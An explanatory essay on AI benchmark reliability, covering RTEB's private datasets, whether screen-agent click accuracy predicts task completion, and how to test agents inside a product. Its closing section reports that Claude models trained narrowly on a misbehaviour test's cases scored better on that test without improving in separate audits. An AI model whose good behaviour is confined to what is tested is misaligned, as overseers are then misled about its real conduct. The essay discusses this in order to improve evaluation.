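A newer benchmark, RTEB, keeps some of its datasets private. Hugging Face's *Introducing RTEB* (2025) explains that anyone can inspect the open datasets and reproduce their results, while the maintainers run the tests on the private ones. It says an overfitted model is expected to do much worse on the private datasets, and reports that some models do.

Differences in language could also explain that drop. According to the announcement's lists, 7 of the 13 private datasets are in German, French or Japanese, while only 4 of the 20 open ones are non-English or multilingual. A model trained mainly on English could therefore do worse on the private datasets without having overfitted. One reader observed this pattern in the comments. The maintainers could check by comparing open and private results within one language and subject, such as English finance.

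Private datasets may also contain familiar text. One of RTEB's private datasets reuses TAT-QA, a public collection of questions about financial tables, and another draws on public question-and-answer data. Keeping the final datasets private prevents developers from downloading the exact test items, but a model may still have seen the underlying documents.

The description of a 2026 discussion at ICLR, a machine-learning conference, goes further and argues for benchmarks that organisers never release and continually refresh, on the grounds that a model can't train on a benchmark it has never seen. But testing a commercial model means sending it the items, which its developers may then be able to store. Developers who can submit many versions can also choose the one with the highest private score. Organisers can limit submissions and replace items, but outsiders then have to trust them about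 label quality as well. RTEB's mixture of open and private datasets seems the better compromise, provided that the two parts are similar enough to compare.

### From correct clicks to completed tasks

Shi and colleagues tested whether a screen agent could finish tasks, which is what its users want. GPT-4o planned each step and wrote an instruction, and a separate model carried it out on the screen. They used desktop tasks from OSWorld and phone tasks from AndroidWorld.

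| Clicking model | Average of five grounding benchmarks | OSWorld-G, refined wording | OSWorld tasks completed | AndroidWorld tasks completed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 57.8% | 64.2% | 19.1% | 37.9% |
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 65.2% | 65.3% | 40.2% | 68.9% |
| BiGrounder-4B | 72.8% | 69.5% | 42.8% | 72.4% |

BiGrounder gained an average of 7.6 points over Qwen3-VL-4B on the grounding benchmarks, but only 2.6 on OSWorld and 3.5 on AndroidWorld. It gained 4.2 points on OSWorld-G, the grounding benchmark closest to OSWorld, whose screenshots come from OSWorld runs. The OSWorld-G gain was therefore a better predictor of the OSWorld gain than the average was, although one comparison can't show that this holds generally.

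The agent gains are also uncertain. The 2.6-point gain on OSWorld is about 10 of its 369 tasks, and the 3.5-point gain on AndroidWorld is about four of its 116. Shi and colleagues ran each model three times and report standard deviations of 0.5 to 0.9 points, but these describe repeated runs on the same tasks and, as Wang points out, leave out the error from the choice of tasks. For a single run on 369 tasks, Wang's rule gives a margin of about 5 points. Averaging three runs reduces it somewhat, but a different set of tasks could still have produced no gain.

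There is no fixed exchange rate between correct clicks and completed tasks. Suppose the planner fails on half the tasks however good the clicking is, and each of the others requires five correct clicks. Raising click accuracy from 95% to 97% has very different effects depending on whether the agent can recover from a miss:

| | Tasks completed at 95% | Tasks completed at 97% | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
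| One attempt at each click | 0.5 × 0.95⁵ = 38.7% | 0.5 × 0.97⁵ = 42.9% | 4.2 points |
| Two independent attempts at each click | 0.5 × 0.9975⁵ = 49.4% | 0.5 × 0.9991⁵ = 49.8% | 0.4 points |

If a single missed click fails the whole task, the risk of failure accumulates with each click, so a small improvement in click accuracy can have a larger effect on task completion. Most of that benefit disappears when the agent notices a miss and tries again.

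UI-TARS-1.5-7B is only 1.1 points behind Qwen3-VL-4B on OSWorld-G but 21.1 points behind on OSWorld. The larger gap may come from how well each model follows GPT-4o's instructions, or from actions other than clicking, such as dragging and typing. The two models may also have been tested under slightly different conditions, since Shi and colleagues mark only the Qwen3-VL-4B result among the comparison models as their own. Wang and colleagues list the same UI-TARS model at 27.4% on OSWorld, with no separate planner mentioned, and GTA1 at 45.2% with OpenAI's o3 as the planner. The gap between those two scores can't be attributed to GTA1's clicking alone, because o3 may have contributed to it.

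### Do grounding benchmarks rank models correctly?

A benchmark could still be useful for choosing a model if it ranked models correctly. The Phi-Ground report allows a partial check. Zhang and colleagues tested ten models on several benchmarks and on Showdown, a set of 557 clicks recorded while people carried out tasks on a Mac. Showdown tests single clicks, not whole tasks, but the clicks come from people's work rather than from annotators choosing interesting targets.

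A rank correlation is 1 if two tests put the models in the same order and around 0 if the orders are unrelated. Calculated from the published scores with each benchmark's own instructions, the correlations with Showdown are:

| | ScreenSpot-Pro | ScreenSpot-v2 |
|---|---|---|
| All ten models | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| The six best on Showdown | 0.49 | 0.43 |

Both benchmarks separate weak models from strong ones, with SeeClick and OS-Atlas-4B in the bottom two on all three tests. The benchmarks are much less helpful for choosing among good models, which is the choice a buyer usually faces. Phi-Ground-7B, for instance, is first of the ten on ScreenSpot-Pro, seventh on ScreenSpot-v2 and third on Showdown. A correlation near 0.5 is very uncertain with only six models, and all of these models are now old. Repeating the calculation with current models and completed tasks would be more useful, provided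 every model worked with the same planner.

Zhou and colleagues describe similar limits for language models. A model's score of 79.8% on a mathematics competition, for example, doesn't help to predict whether it will solve a particular problem from that competition, easy or hard, and the score extrapolates poorly to other mathematics benchmarks. Their demand scales allow a more specific prediction. If a model's levels on four abilities are 1, 2, 4 and 2, and a task requires 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail because its second ability is too low. For tasks on screens, the demands might include seeing small targets, knowing the software and interpreting positions. A buyer whose tasks need only the first two could then ignore a low score on spatial instructions.

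### Testing in the intended product

A small test in the product itself can answer questions that public benchmarks can't. A buyer could record 200 steps from ordinary work, keep the instructions the planner generates, and mark the acceptable places to click. At 80% accuracy, the margin of error would be about 5.5 points if the steps were independent. It would be larger if they came from a few long tasks, so 200 steps from 100 tasks would give a more precise estimate than 200 steps from ten.

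The buyer can test whether better clicking would help by running the whole agent while a person corrects each wrong click. Suppose the agent completes 43% of tasks on its own and 50% with corrected clicks. Better clicking would then add at most about 7 points, and fixing the remaining failures would require a better planner or better error handling. If corrected clicks raised completion to 80%, replacing the clicking model would help much more.

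The buyer should also account for the consequences of failures. A misplaced click that opens the wrong menu wastes a few seconds, but one that deletes a file may destroy a day's work. Two models with the same completion rate can differ greatly in how often they make such destructive errors, which neither click accuracy nor completion rate measures.

### A case from alignment training

The same problem is harder when developers test whether a model behaves well, because serious misbehaviour in use may be rare. In *Teaching Claude Why* (May 2026), Kutasov and colleagues trained older versions of Anthropic's Claude in several ways and measured their misbehaviour on a test built from fictional dilemmas. Training on cases like those in the test improved the test score but not the results of separate audits of the model's behaviour.

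Other training had broader effects. Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced its own misbehaviour on the test to about zero, even though giving advice is quite different from acting in the test's scenarios. Training on stories of AI systems behaving well also helped, as did training on documents about Claude's constitution, which sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

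Someone who saw only the score on the fictional dilemmas could have mistaken the effect of narrow training for a general improvement. The separate audits showed the difference, much as the benchmarks unrelated to GroundCUA do for models that improve mainly on UI-Vision. Audits can do this only if developers keep the audit cases out of training and don't use the results to choose between versions. If they do use the results to choose a version, they need a separate set of cases to check it.
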